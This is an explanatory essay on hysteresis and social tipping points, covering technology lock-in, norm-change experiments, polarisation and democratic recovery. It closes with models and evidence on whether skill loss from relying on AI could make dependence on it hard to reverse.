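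Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that if retraining paid for itself in ten days, any company with a large typing pool could have profited by switching on its own. So either leaving QWERTY was cheap, or it wasn't worth doing. They make a similar case about video recorders. Sony's Betamax went on sale first and led early, but VHS overtook it, largely because VHS tapes could hold a whole film.

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) argues that a critic of a technology would have to prove that a better alternative was known and that switching was worth the cost. This is much harder than showing that history influenced the outcome, or that people would have chosen differently with hindsight, and the paper finds no convincing case. It adds that the owner of a superior technology has a reason to subsidise its first users, as a patient investor would with Arthur's technology B.

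This is a strong reply to the claim that markets often get stuck with bad technologies, but it does little to refute hysteresis, because a technology can be very expensive to leave even if it is not inferior. The argument about owners also does not apply where nobody owns the alternative or could charge for it.

### Why the remedies differ

A firm may respond to a change in what it expects, but people have to change a lake's physical condition to clear it, because a promise about future pollution cannot remove phosphorus already in the water. Suppose Dixit's firm is outside the market and the price is 1.2. If someone credibly guaranteed that price permanently, the firm would enter at once, because 1.2 is above its full cost of 1.10. It would enter without any change in the current price, although the guarantor would have to cover the difference if the market fell.

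At 1.2, waiting is worth only about 1.05 more than entering, so a one-off subsidy of that size, roughly a quarter of the entry cost, would also get the firm to enter. But the firm has to believe that the offer will not be repeated, or it has one more reason to wait.

Neither measure addresses the insiders' power over wages. Blanchard and Summers suggest giving more workers a stake in the bargaining, for instance by sharing the available work among more people, and they doubt that weakening unions would do much. Where increasing returns are the obstacle, a subsidy for a rival technology has to outweigh the leading technology's whole advantage. Making the two compatible may be cheaper, because people who switch would still benefit from everyone else's earlier choices.

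## Can a social norm or a political order be tipped back?

A social norm is a rule that people follow because they believe most others follow it and expect them to do the same. As with the buyers in Arthur's model of competing technologies, each person's best choice depends on what everyone else chooses. Sociologists and economists have a good account of how such choices can add up to a sudden change, but they have studied much less how such a change can be reversed.

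### How one person can stop a riot

Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person does. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

Suppose each person in a crowd of 100 will riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, one person breaks a window and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to just 49.51, yet someone who saw only the outcomes would probably think that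 the two crowds held very different views.

Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to one person's threshold. In the second crowd, a single person who joins on impulse would set off the whole riot. If each of the 99 bystanders has a 1% chance of doing so in any given minute, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. The calm in the second crowd is therefore a short-lived metastable state.

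### Why starting and stopping can take different numbers

The economist Thomas Schelling developed similar models at about the same time and found that a group can have several equilibria. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling's examples ranged from applause and jaywalking to bank runs and revolutions.

Suppose the 100 residents of a village decide each week whether to boycott a shop. Ten always boycott it and ten never do. The other 80 boycott it if at least 40 people did so the week before. The boycott can settle at either 10 people or 90. Thirty more people have to join for one week to move it from 10 to 90, and 51 of the 90 have to stop for one week to move it back.

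The gap is even wider if people act on the lever instead of the state. Suppose the lever is the shop's prices, and each 1% increase lowers the threshold of the 80 undecided residents by one person. A 30% increase lowers their threshold from 40 to 10, and they join the boycott. If the owner then restores the old prices, the threshold returns to 40, but 90 people are now boycotting, so they continue. The owner has to cut prices to more than 50% below their original level before the boycott collapses. The hysteresis gap is 80 percentage points, one for each person whose choice depends on what the others do.

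Granovetter's first crowd behaves differently, because raising every threshold by 2 would be enough to end the riot, with people leaving one at a time. A cascade can therefore draw in everybody and still be easy to reverse if people's thresholds are evenly spread. The gap between the conditions that start a cascade and those that reverse it is wide when many people have similar thresholds, because they hold out together and, once they have joined, stay together. It is wider still if people who stop face a penalty that those who never joined did not.

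### Hidden preferences

In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran argued that people often support in public what they oppose in private, which he called preference falsification. In his account, people weigh the danger of open opposition against the discomfort of pretending. The danger falls as the opposition grows, so each person has a threshold at which they stop pretending. A small incident may therefore be enough to bring down a regime that almost everyone praises.

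Kuran applied the idea to the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, which surprised even the people who took part. In a survey he cites, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had surprised them completely, and only 5% said they had expected it.

If Kuran is right, how stable a political order looks is poor evidence of how hard it would be to reverse. In the ball-and-valleys picture, observers can see where the ball is but not the height of the hill beside it. The same applies after a revolution, when supporters of the old order have reason to keep quiet, so the new order may look more popular than it is.

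Nobody can measure hidden thresholds in advance, so the theory is better at explaining why revolutions come as a surprise than at predicting them. Outside conditions had also changed by 1989. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the governments of Eastern Europe, which made opposition less dangerous. The revolutions therefore do not show that a regime can fall without a change in outside conditions.

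### Experiments on overturning a norm

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a committed minority must be to change a convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon agreed on one name.

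The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most of the other members adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

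People have since applied the 25% figure much more widely than the experiment supports. The essay *Social tipping points are probably overrated* quotes the environmental campaigner George Monbiot, who cites a threshold of roughly 25% in arguing for a movement to change the whole political system. But Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25% to be a universal value. Their participants had no attachment to either name, and in the theory behind the experiment, the threshold depends on how long people's memories are.

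In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied norms that had become harmful. They divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, most with 20 members. In each round, members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. If their choices differed, each paid a penalty that rose with the number of members who chose the other colour. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one and at random, members began to earn more from green, until all of them would have been better off if the society had switched.

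Let *b* be the extra reward for choosing green and *p* the maximum penalty. The share of members who must have switched before it pays an ordinary member to follow is

f = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

Andreoni and colleagues call the critical share the tipping threshold, but it is a value of the state, not of the lever, so it corresponds to the hilltop between the valleys. The critical share is 43% when the reward is 14% of the maximum penalty, and 30% when the reward is 40%. Their model predicted that societies would switch if the share was below about 35%.

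| Condition | Critical share | Societies that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger reward for green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Societies of 10 members | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Bonus for the first to switch | 43% | 3 of 6 |
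| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The prediction was right for 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions. The model also correctly predicts the result for every group in Centola and colleagues' experiment.

When members could set the penalty, they raised it over time, especially after paying a large one themselves. The higher penalties protected them from the cost of a transition but kept them in a norm that was bad for everyone. Most of those who tried to start a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout, even in societies that eventually switched.

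Five out of six societies switched when a simple poll was added, compared with none without it, which supports Kuran's account by showing that revealing preferences can matter. The account needs qualifying, though, because the baseline societies did not switch even though the instructions had told everyone how quickly preferences would shift. People can therefore be stuck even when they know that most others want a change. The poll may have worked mainly by giving them a shared signal to act on.

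### Has anyone tested the way back?

Neither experiment tested whether the change could be reversed. Centola and colleagues kept the number of confederates fixed and did not withdraw them after the convention had changed. In their model, each person chooses a name based on about the last 12 interactions, so once everyone used the new name, the confederates could leave without any effect. Restoring the old name would take a new committed minority of about a quarter of the group. Similarly, in the lake with *b* = 0.48, completely removing the original pressure is not enough to reverse the change.

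In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, preferences moved only from blue to green. Their results still allow a rough prediction about the way back, because a critical share of 35% corresponds to a reward of 0.3 times the maximum penalty. If the maximum penalty is 10, green has to be better than blue by about 3 before a society leaves blue. Since the two colours are otherwise interchangeable, blue would have to be better than green by about 3 before the society returned. The gap between these two tipping points, about 6, would double if the penalty doubled. An experiment that shifted preferences back could easily test this.

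*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) is the closest thing to such a test with people. Each day for 28 days, 286 participants joined new groups of six and received 100 points each. If a group contributed 300 points in total, its members kept what they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing it all. Some participants faced a 90% risk of loss for the first 14 days and a 60% risk for the rest. Others faced these risks in the reverse order.

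When the risk rose, contributions immediately reached 52 points, the level among people who had faced the high risk from the start. When the risk fell, people still gave 49.3 points the next day, compared with 46.7 among those who had faced the low risk all along. But their contributions declined by about a third of a point a day, and at that rate the excess would disappear in about eight days. This looks more like a slow response than hysteresis.

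Another of their results suggests that earlier conditions can have a longer-lasting effect. At 90% risk, 82% of groups reached the target if their members had started at that risk, but only 67% did if their members had faced the lower risk first. However, the two sets of participants took part in different months, and 20 people left or were excluded from one set but only three from the other, so their history may not explain the whole difference.

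*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports experiments in 134 Honduran villages in which people chose how much to contribute to a shared fund. Groups tended to settle into either low or high cooperation, and they moved from high to low more often than from low to high, so cooperation was easier to lose than to regain. But because the rules stayed the same, the experiments don't show how far an outside condition would have to change to bring cooperation back.

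Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran a naming game like that of Centola and colleagues with language models instead of people. The size of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention depended on which convention it was. Populations of one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, abandoned the weaker convention without any committed minority. Switching was easier in one direction than the other because the models favour one of the names, not because of the population's history. Similarly, a norm that suits people better would be easier to establish than to remove, with or without hysteresis.

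### Political polarisation that outlives its cause

Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Polarization and tipping points*, used a computer model to ask whether a divided legislature could come back together. It has 100 members in two equal parties, each with a position on ten issues. In every step, one member encounters another at random and moves either closer to that person's positions or further away. The outcome depends on the distance between them:

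distance = β × party difference + (1 − β) × issue difference

The party difference is 0 within a party and 1 between parties, and β is the weight that members give to party. The issue difference runs from 0 to 1. Members are more likely to move away when the distance is greater. A second setting, α, represents intolerance, and raising it makes members move away at smaller distances.

The formula explains how polarisation can outlast the party loyalty that caused it. The following figures use the model's equations with α = 0.3 and give the chance that a member moves closer to someone from the other party:

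| Situation | Party has no weight (β = 0) | Party has a high weight (β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Members differ little on the issues (difference 0.2) | 99% | 20% |
| Members of the two parties disagree completely (difference 1) | 5% | 5% |

Party loyalty (β) initially determines whether the parties drift apart. Once they disagree about everything, the distance between them is 1 whatever the value of β, so weakening party loyalty makes no difference. In the simulations with α = 0.1, polarisation fell only after β had dropped far below the level at which polarisation had risen. With α = 0.3, it did not fall even when β reached zero.

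Macy and colleagues also simulated a common threat, such as a pandemic, by adding an eleventh issue on which all legislators initially agreed. If legislators gave this issue enough weight, they reunited even when they had been almost completely polarised. With too little weight, the old divisions spread to the new issue. At intermediate weights, the outcome depended on how polarised the legislature already was, and sometimes on chance, since runs with identical settings ended in opposite ways.

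A second model, in *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* (Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), also produces hysteresis. But a model can only show what follows from its assumptions. Macy and colleagues assume that members with similar positions move closer together and that members with very different positions move further apart, and their simulations can't show how strong this feedback is in real life. They say they have not calibrated their model to data and make no claim about its predictive accuracy. Their model also leaves out voters and elections. Its members keep their seats for ever, whereas a real legislature can become less polarised when new members replace existing ones.

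*Polarized America* (2006), by McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal, uses voting records to trace the distance between the parties in the US Congress. The distance was large around 1900, narrowed over the following decades, stayed small in the middle of the century and widened again from the 1970s. High polarisation is therefore not an absorbing state, one that a system can never leave. But the decline took decades and spanned two world wars and a depression, so the return threshold could still be far below the tipping threshold.

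### Do democracies recover?

Besides polarisation, a political order can change through the collapse of democracy, which Abrams and colleagues list as an example of a tipping point. They say the collapse persists because institutions have to be rebuilt, but they give no figures on how often countries succeed in rebuilding them.

Using yearly ratings of how democratic each country is, Boese, Edgell and colleagues found in *How democracies prevail* (2021) that once a democracy begins a substantial decline, it has only about a one in five chance of avoiding breakdown. One would expect this if the decline reinforces itself, for instance because a government that controls the courts can more easily take control of the press.

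Many countries that become less democratic later recover, and a country can lose its democracy completely and still regain it a few years later. *When autocratization is reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025) counted 102 cases since 1900 in which a country became less democratic and soon afterwards more so. These made up 52% of all episodes of decline, and 73% of those in the last 30 years. In about 90% of the 102 cases, democracy returned to its earlier level or a higher one.

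Some recoveries may not last. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) argues that many countries counted as recovered soon start declining again, because the earlier decline weakened their institutions. A country that moves back and forth has two metastable states at most, and neither is close to irreversible.

These data are a serious problem for the claim that democratic breakdown is usually permanent, but they can't show whether it involves hysteresis. They track how democratic a country is, but not the conditions that affect it. To measure the gap between the thresholds for breakdown and recovery, researchers would need to know, for example, how severe an economic crisis was when democracy failed and how far conditions had improved when it returned. Countries also learn from the first collapse and change their constitutions, so the recovery threshold may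 be that of a different political system.

### The dispute over social tipping points

Manjana Milkoreit's review of definitions found that social scientists seldom show that a system has alternative stable states. *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2022), also by Milkoreit, examined articles that present social tipping points as a solution to climate change and found that researchers often used the label prematurely and without defining it. A rapid change in behaviour may simply follow a rapid change in prices or laws. To show that it was a tipping point, researchers would have to show that feedback carried the change further and that it would persist if the prices or laws changed back.

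The favourite examples may also be unrepresentative. Between 4:50 and 5:00 on the morning of 3 September 1967, all traffic in Sweden had to stop and move from the left side of the road to the right. Efferson (2021), in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, calls this metaphor for social tipping "arguably too compelling". All drivers want only to be on the same side as everyone else, and their preferences do not change. Few other norms are like this. Efferson argues that if people are split into groups that define themselves against each other, there may be no tipping point, and persuading one group may harden the other's opposition.

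*Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment run around the 2020 US elections. Participants first settled on a shared choice, and the researchers then changed the incentives to favour another. When the choices had neutral labels, groups moved quickly to the new norm. When partisan political images stood for the same choices, with the same payments, groups got stuck in costly disagreement. A threshold measured with meaningless names or colours may therefore be a poor guide to a norm that people identify with.

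Another objection is that people, unlike phosphorus in a lake, can foresee a threshold and move it. The participants who raised the penalties for nonconformity did this, and so made their own norm harder to leave. A government that fears a cascade can arrest the first few protesters, perhaps with the help of AI surveillance, or make concessions before others join them. Its opponents can publish a poll or agree on a date for a strike. If each side responds to the other's estimate of the threshold, that estimate may be out of date as soon as it is published.

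Abrams and colleagues, who include Milkoreit, accept much of this. They rate threshold behaviour as weaker in social systems than in climate or ecological ones because people can shift the thresholds, and they describe persistence as moderate because collective action may reverse the change. But they regard these as differences of degree. A threshold that people can move is still a threshold, and some ways of moving it, such as repression and buying off opponents, make the new state more persistent.

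This is a fair defence of the concept, though it gives little support to particular numbers. The experiments show that real groups can have a critical share and that its size depends on rewards, penalties and expectations. They don't show that any given society has one, or how hard a return would be. The difficulty of returning may depend most on whether anyone can get people to change their expectations at the same time. A driver in Sweden today would be foolish to go back to the left alone, however many others privately preferred it, but the government could move everyone back in ten minutes after a good deal of preparation. If a country is so divided that no announcement would convince both sides, it can't coordinate a return this way, even if its people would need to change their minds much less.

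## Why might people be unable to give up AI once they rely on it?

People who have relied on AI for years may no longer be able to do their work without it, even if everyone agrees to stop using it. A Swedish driver who went back to driving on the left, by contrast, would still know how to drive. Several models published in 2026 treat the loss of skill from relying on AI as a source of hysteresis.

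### Copying successful colleagues

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) imagines a large group of people who each work either with AI or without it. The state is the share who use AI. Unaided work is worth the person's skill *s*, which runs from 0 to 1 (an expert). AI-assisted work is worth *b* to everyone, whatever their skill, and *b* is the lever. Practice builds skill and reliance on AI erodes it:

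without AI: ds/dt = λ(1 − s)

with AI: ds/dt = −λs

From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague and may copy that colleague's way of working. The chance of copying is one half if the two earn the same, and it rises with how much more the colleague earns. People compare only the earnings they see, so an AI user may copy an expert who works unaided and then produce almost nothing.

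The ratio ρ compares how fast skills change with how fast people switch between the two ways of working. It is 0.4 in Lambiotte's main example. With that value, if people reconsider their choice once a week, an unused skill loses about 63% of its value in five weeks, and practice closes about 63% of the gap to expertise in the same time.

In a population of experts, someone who tries AI earns *b* while everyone else earns 1, so AI spreads only if *b* is above the tipping threshold of 1.

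The way back is harder. In a population that depends fully on AI, a person who stops using it starts with no skill. Their skill grows for as long as they hold out, and others may copy them, but they may also give up. Lambiotte shows that unaided work spreads if the skill of these holdouts, averaged over the time they hold out, exceeds *b*. When earnings have only a slight influence on whom people copy, that average is

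ρ/(1 + ρ)

At ρ = 0.4 this gives a return threshold of 0.29. A holdout surrounded by AI users reconsiders once a week and gives up about half the time, so holdouts last two weeks on average, while skills need five weeks to adapt. In Lambiotte's simulations, where earnings have a stronger influence, the threshold is 0.32 because the least skilled holdouts give up first and those who remain are more skilled on average. When 20 holdouts joined 10,000 dependent AI users in the simulations, their chance of winning over the majority vanished between *b* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.34.

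AI-assisted work would thus have to lose about 70% of the value at which experts took it up before people gave it up again.

### Relearning matters more than forgetting

If skills never eroded, both thresholds would be 1. Erosion lowers the return threshold but leaves the tipping threshold at 1. The speed of erosion affects neither, because everyone is still an expert at the tipping threshold and has already lost all their skills at the return threshold. Only the speed of relearning matters for the return, and doubling it raises the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.49.

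The speed of erosion determines how easily a population tips when *b* lies between the thresholds. At *b* = 0.6, Lambiotte calculates the share of AI users at the hilltop between the two stable states:

| Speed of erosion compared with relearning | AI users at the hilltop |
|---|---|
| Half as fast | 71% |
| Equally fast | 59% |
| Twice as fast | 48% |

These shares apply only once skills have had time to adjust to the level of AI use. A population that has just taken up AI still has most of its skill, and the more slowly that skill erodes, the longer people have to change their minds.

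The width of the gap depends on how soon holdouts give up. Their rate of giving up acts in the formula like an investor's interest rate. Suppose a dependent person could commit to unaided work for good, had enough savings to live on while relearning, and discounted the future at 5% a year. If skills adapt over five weeks, this person would gain by returning as soon as *b* fell below about 0.995. If they adapt over five years, the threshold would be 0.80. Much of the gap between 1 and 0.29 therefore arises because people imitate what they see and don't plan ahead. Lambiotte lists forward-looking decisions among the extensions still to be made. The comparison suggests that paying people while they relearn could narrow the gap considerably, at least for skills that return within months.

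### How long does a bargain have to last?

A population may come to depend on AI while prices are low and stay dependent after they rise. To test this, Lambiotte lets people choose at random 2% of the time when they reconsider, so every population keeps a few AI users and a few people who work unaided. The random choices also halve the hysteresis gap, moving the thresholds to 0.82 and 0.48.

Each simulation started with 10,000 people at *b* = 0.6, where few used AI. Lambiotte raised *b* to 1.2 for a time and then restored it to 0.6. After a boost of 15 time units, none of the 20 simulated populations stayed reliant on AI. After 16 units, 30% did, and after 17 or more, all did. If people reconsider weekly, the boost must last about four months for reliance to persist.

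The critical length depends on how fast skills erode and how often people experiment. It was about 37 time units when skills eroded at a quarter of the speed of relearning, and 11 when they eroded at four times the speed of relearning. When people chose at random on only 0.5% of occasions, AI took longer to catch on, and the critical length rose to about 24 units and became less sharp.

A population counted as reliant if more than half still used AI 400 time units after the boost. Lambiotte notes that chance would eventually end either state, so strictly both are metastable. The switch between 15 and 17 units is near-certain partly because the people in the model are all alike and equally likely to meet, whereas real firms would probably pass the point of no return at different times.

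In this model too, the hysteresis gap looks wider than it is if *b* changes quickly. When Lambiotte raised *b* from 0.1 to 1.2 and lowered it again over about 70 years each way (at one reconsideration a week), AI use crossed 50% at 0.86 on the way up and 0.45 on the way down, close to the true thresholds. When each sweep took about two years, the crossings came at 1.11 and 0.19. Treating these as the thresholds would overestimate the gap almost threefold. Since the price and quality of AI change quickly, a similar error would be easy to make with real data.

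### When everyone's work looks alike

AI-assisted work may become less distinctive, and so less valuable, as more people use the same tools. Lambiotte models this crowding by setting the value of AI-assisted work to *b* − *cx*, where *x* is the share of people who use AI and *c* is the strength of the crowding effect.

Crowding does not change the tipping threshold, because the first AI user has no other users to crowd. It does raise the return threshold by *c*, because everyone in a fully dependent population suffers the whole loss. With ρ = 0.4 and *c* = 0.3, people return when *b* falls to 0.62 instead of 0.32. If *c* is above 0.68, the hysteresis disappears. At *c* = 0.8, AI use would rise steadily from nobody at *b* = 1 to everybody at *b* = 1.12, and fall along the same path.

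Hysteresis also weakens if skill makes AI more useful, for example because an expert can spot its mistakes. In a version of the model with mild crowding and some random choice, the gap between the thresholds is 0.24 when skill adds nothing to AI-assisted work. It falls to 0.05 when an expert gets 0.4 more out of AI than someone with no skill. The basic model, in which AI is equally useful to everyone, is therefore close to a worst case.

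### Why average skill is misleading

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) independently developed a very similar model in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*. They first gave everyone the population's average skill. With moderate crowding, the population tipped at about 0.93 and returned at about 0.33. When they instead tracked each person's skill separately, with skills adapting about as fast as people switched, the thresholds moved to 0.96 and 0.79, which shrank the gap from 0.60 to 0.17.

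The gap shrinks because people who still work without AI keep practising. They stay more skilled than the average person, so unaided work remains attractive even when most others have lost their skill. However, if people stick with one way of working for a long time, the population can split into experts and people who can do very little without AI.

Two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can have opposite outcomes, so a survey that reported only those two measures could not distinguish them. Lambiotte simulated populations in which 70% used AI and the average skill was 0.6, with each person starting as either an expert or completely unskilled. According to the boundary fitted to those simulations, the population returns to unaided work if all the non-users and 43% of the AI users are experts. If 30% of the non-users and 73% of the AI users are experts,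 everyone ends up using AI. A unit of skill counts about three times as much towards a return when a non-user has it, because an AI user's skill is fading.

An improvement in AI can make it harder to give up without making it noticeably easier to adopt. Frigerio and colleagues find that more varied AI output reduces crowding, which barely changes the tipping threshold (0.95 instead of 0.96) but lowers the return threshold from 0.79 to 0.65. They don't recommend making AI output more uniform, since variety may have other benefits.

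Frigerio and colleagues also propose a way to measure ρ:

ρ = 0.69 × (how long people's choices persist) / (half-life of an unpractised skill)

Unpractised cognitive skills have estimated half-lives of weeks to months. If a skill halves in two months and people keep to their choices for about one month, ρ is about 0.35, close to the value in Lambiotte's example. People who reconsider every few days would have a much lower ρ and a lower return threshold.

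### What if beginners learn very slowly?

In both these models, people with no skill learn fastest. Two other models assume the opposite, and in both of those, dependence on AI can be nearly irreversible.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) follows a population's capability *H* and the share *D* of its tasks that it delegates to AI:

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, which requires practice (1 − D) and existing capability (H + 0.01), and the second represents forgetting. In a second equation, people delegate more when AI is more capable than they are and when others delegate.

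*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which people maintain by exploring and experimenting. The learning term contains z^γ(1 − z), where *z* is that ability and γ is greater than 1. Battu justifies this form by arguing that an organisation needs mentors, routines and a base of knowledge to turn an hour of exploration into new ability.

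The table gives the speed of learning under each rule for someone who practises full-time, with every learning-rate setting at 1 and Battu's γ at 2:

| Current skill | Lambiotte, Frigerio and colleagues | Park and colleagues | Battu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

In Park and colleagues' model, a complete beginner learns at about a twenty-fifth of the speed of someone halfway to mastery. Without the 0.01 in the learning rule, a population that had lost all its capability could never regain any, so full dependence would be an absorbing state. With the 0.01, it is nearly absorbing. Both results follow from the learning rule, which Park and colleagues chose before running any simulation. They justify the rule on the grounds that people can't learn calculus without algebra, but they do not measure how slowly people relearn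 a skill they once had.

The paper gives inconsistent estimates of the delay. It states that a population with no capability would need about 2,000 time units without AI to regain half, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Solving the paper's equation with its own settings gives about 92 time units, and another part of the paper puts the recovery time at 77.8. Full delegation takes 23 time units to halve the population's capability and about 150 to reduce it by 99%, so relearning from nothing is slow in this model but no slower than losing nearly all capability.

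The more serious obstacle is that nobody starts relearning. In the model, full delegation is stable even if AI becomes useless, because people with no capability of their own keep delegating when everyone else does. There is no return threshold, as in the lake that stays murky after all inflow stops. But this assumes that people keep using a tool out of conformity even when they get nothing from it, which is hard to believe of anyone whose income depends on the results.

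Battu's model works in a similar way, with the intensity of AI use as the variable that triggers the collapse. In the main example, where full use is 1, ability collapses once use passes 0.58. Ability is still 0.71 when use is 0.5, so there is little warning. If people later stop using AI altogether, ability recovers only if it is still above 0.046, and otherwise keeps falling. Starting from the healthy state, full AI use takes about five time units to push ability that low. One time unit is the time in which ability would fall by 63% without any exploration.

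These results depend on γ and on whether AI use raises or lowers people's ability. Battu notes that if γ is below 1, recovery is smooth, without a collapse. If AI helps people explore, for instance by proposing rival hypotheses for them to test, more use raises their ability.

The right rule may depend on how many people have lost the skill. One accountant who has forgotten how to prepare accounts by hand can ask a colleague, which fits Lambiotte's rule. If the whole profession has forgotten, nobody may be left to teach the skill, which is closer to Battu's rule.

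### When giving up AI is bad for one's career

People may also keep using AI because they would be worse off if they stopped alone. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which delegating benefits each individual but lowers the standards of knowledge that everyone shares. Shared norms and institutional rules could change the outcome.

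*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) combines such pressure with skill loss in a model of financial markets. It cites a 2025 industry survey in which about 91% of hedge funds used AI tools or planned to. In the model, fund managers choose between AI and their own judgement, and a manager who departs from the consensus and does badly may be dismissed. The lever is the strength of this career pressure. As managers rely on AI, their own forecasts become less accurate.

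In a simulation of 500 institutions, the move to widespread AI use took about 8 years. After the career pressure ended, the move back took more than 15. A slow return alone does not prove hysteresis, but Meng and Chen also derive a gap between the two thresholds, which widens with faster skill loss and longer reliance on AI.

Meng and Chen's model has hysteresis even without skill loss because, as with the village boycott, it has two stable states, in this case two levels of AI use over a range of career pressures. Their further claim that models of this kind have no hysteresis without skill loss, or something else that accumulates over time, is therefore too strong. They treat the change as reversible once low AI use becomes possible again, but a market would not return to low use while high use remained stable. Skill loss widens a gap that already exists in their model.

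### Have people actually lost skills?

Doctors provide some of the most direct evidence. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a relative fall of 21%. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall.

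Bastani and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with a stronger design in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. They randomly assigned nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey to practise mathematics with or without GPT-4 in four 90-minute sessions. Students with ordinary access did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers did not do significantly worse on the exam.

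The endoscopists seem to have lost a skill they had, whereas the students failed to acquire one. Lambiotte models the loss of existing skills, and points out that researchers have measured this less often than the failure to acquire new ones. Frigerio and colleagues also cite randomised experiments in which help from AI made people worse at mathematics and reading when they later worked without it, but they caution that most such evidence concerns short-term effects.

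The speed of relearning matters most for hysteresis, but neither the colonoscopy study nor the school experiment measured it. The endoscopists were still using AI for some of their patients, and the students took their exam without further practice.

Older research on memory gives some grounds for optimism that people could recover skills they stop using. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and found that relearning a list after a month took about a fifth less effort than learning it the first time. In *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984), Harry Bahrick tested more than 700 people who had studied Spanish at school. Their knowledge declined for three to six years, then what remained stayed almost unchanged for up to 30 years. If professional skills behave like this, people do not lose them completely and have an advantage over beginners when relearning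 them.

But vocabulary is much simpler than colonoscopy, and people who never learned a skill have no earlier knowledge of it to build on. Going back to working without AI may therefore become harder as one generation replaces another, even if individuals relearn quickly. Park and colleagues simulate this turnover by replacing 2% of the people at each step with newcomers who have the population's average capability. As the average falls, each cohort starts from a lower level.

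Battu proposes an experiment that would test for hysteresis directly. Researchers would bring teams to the same level of AI use by different routes, some after a long period of heavy use, and then give them unfamiliar problems to solve without help. If only current use affected performance, the teams would do equally well. Withdrawing AI and giving randomly chosen teams extra training would help show whether the other teams were recovering slowly or not at all.

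### Which of the models use real data?

Most of the thresholds in these models come from illustrative settings. Only two of the five models that include skill loss draw on data:

| Model | Data used | Main parts not based on data |
|---|---|---|
| Lambiotte | None | All settings |
| Frigerio and colleagues | None | All settings |
| Battu | None | All settings |
| Park and colleagues | Four studies of skill; school mathematics scores in 15 countries | The learning rule and the thresholds |
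| Meng and Chen | Holdings of US investment managers; US share returns | The effect of AI on managers' skill |

Park and colleagues estimated a rate of forgetting from each of four studies, on endoscopists, students, users of satellite navigation and airline pilots. Each study supplied only one data point, so any declining curve would fit. They also treat the Turkish students' 17% shortfall as forgetting, and say that students who had only hints "recovered fully", although those students had no loss to recover from. For satellite navigation, they convert a correlation of −0.68 between use and spatial memory into a decline of about 30%, but a correlation does not measure the size of a decline.

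Park and colleagues' larger test uses 102 national averages from 2003 to 2022 on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, with internet use standing in for delegation. The model fits well with only three settings. But the scores all predate ChatGPT, and the average declined gradually, by 5.6%, so these data can't show whether capability collapses at a threshold or fails to return. The researchers acknowledge this and say the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not their thresholds.

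The best-known threshold comes from simulations in which human capability falls most steeply when AI reaches about 85% of expert performance. A different starting point could move this threshold. The simulations began with an average capability of 0.8 and 10% of tasks delegated, but in the underlying equations, both independence and full dependence are stable whenever AI performs below 100% of expert level, so the outcome depends on where the population starts.

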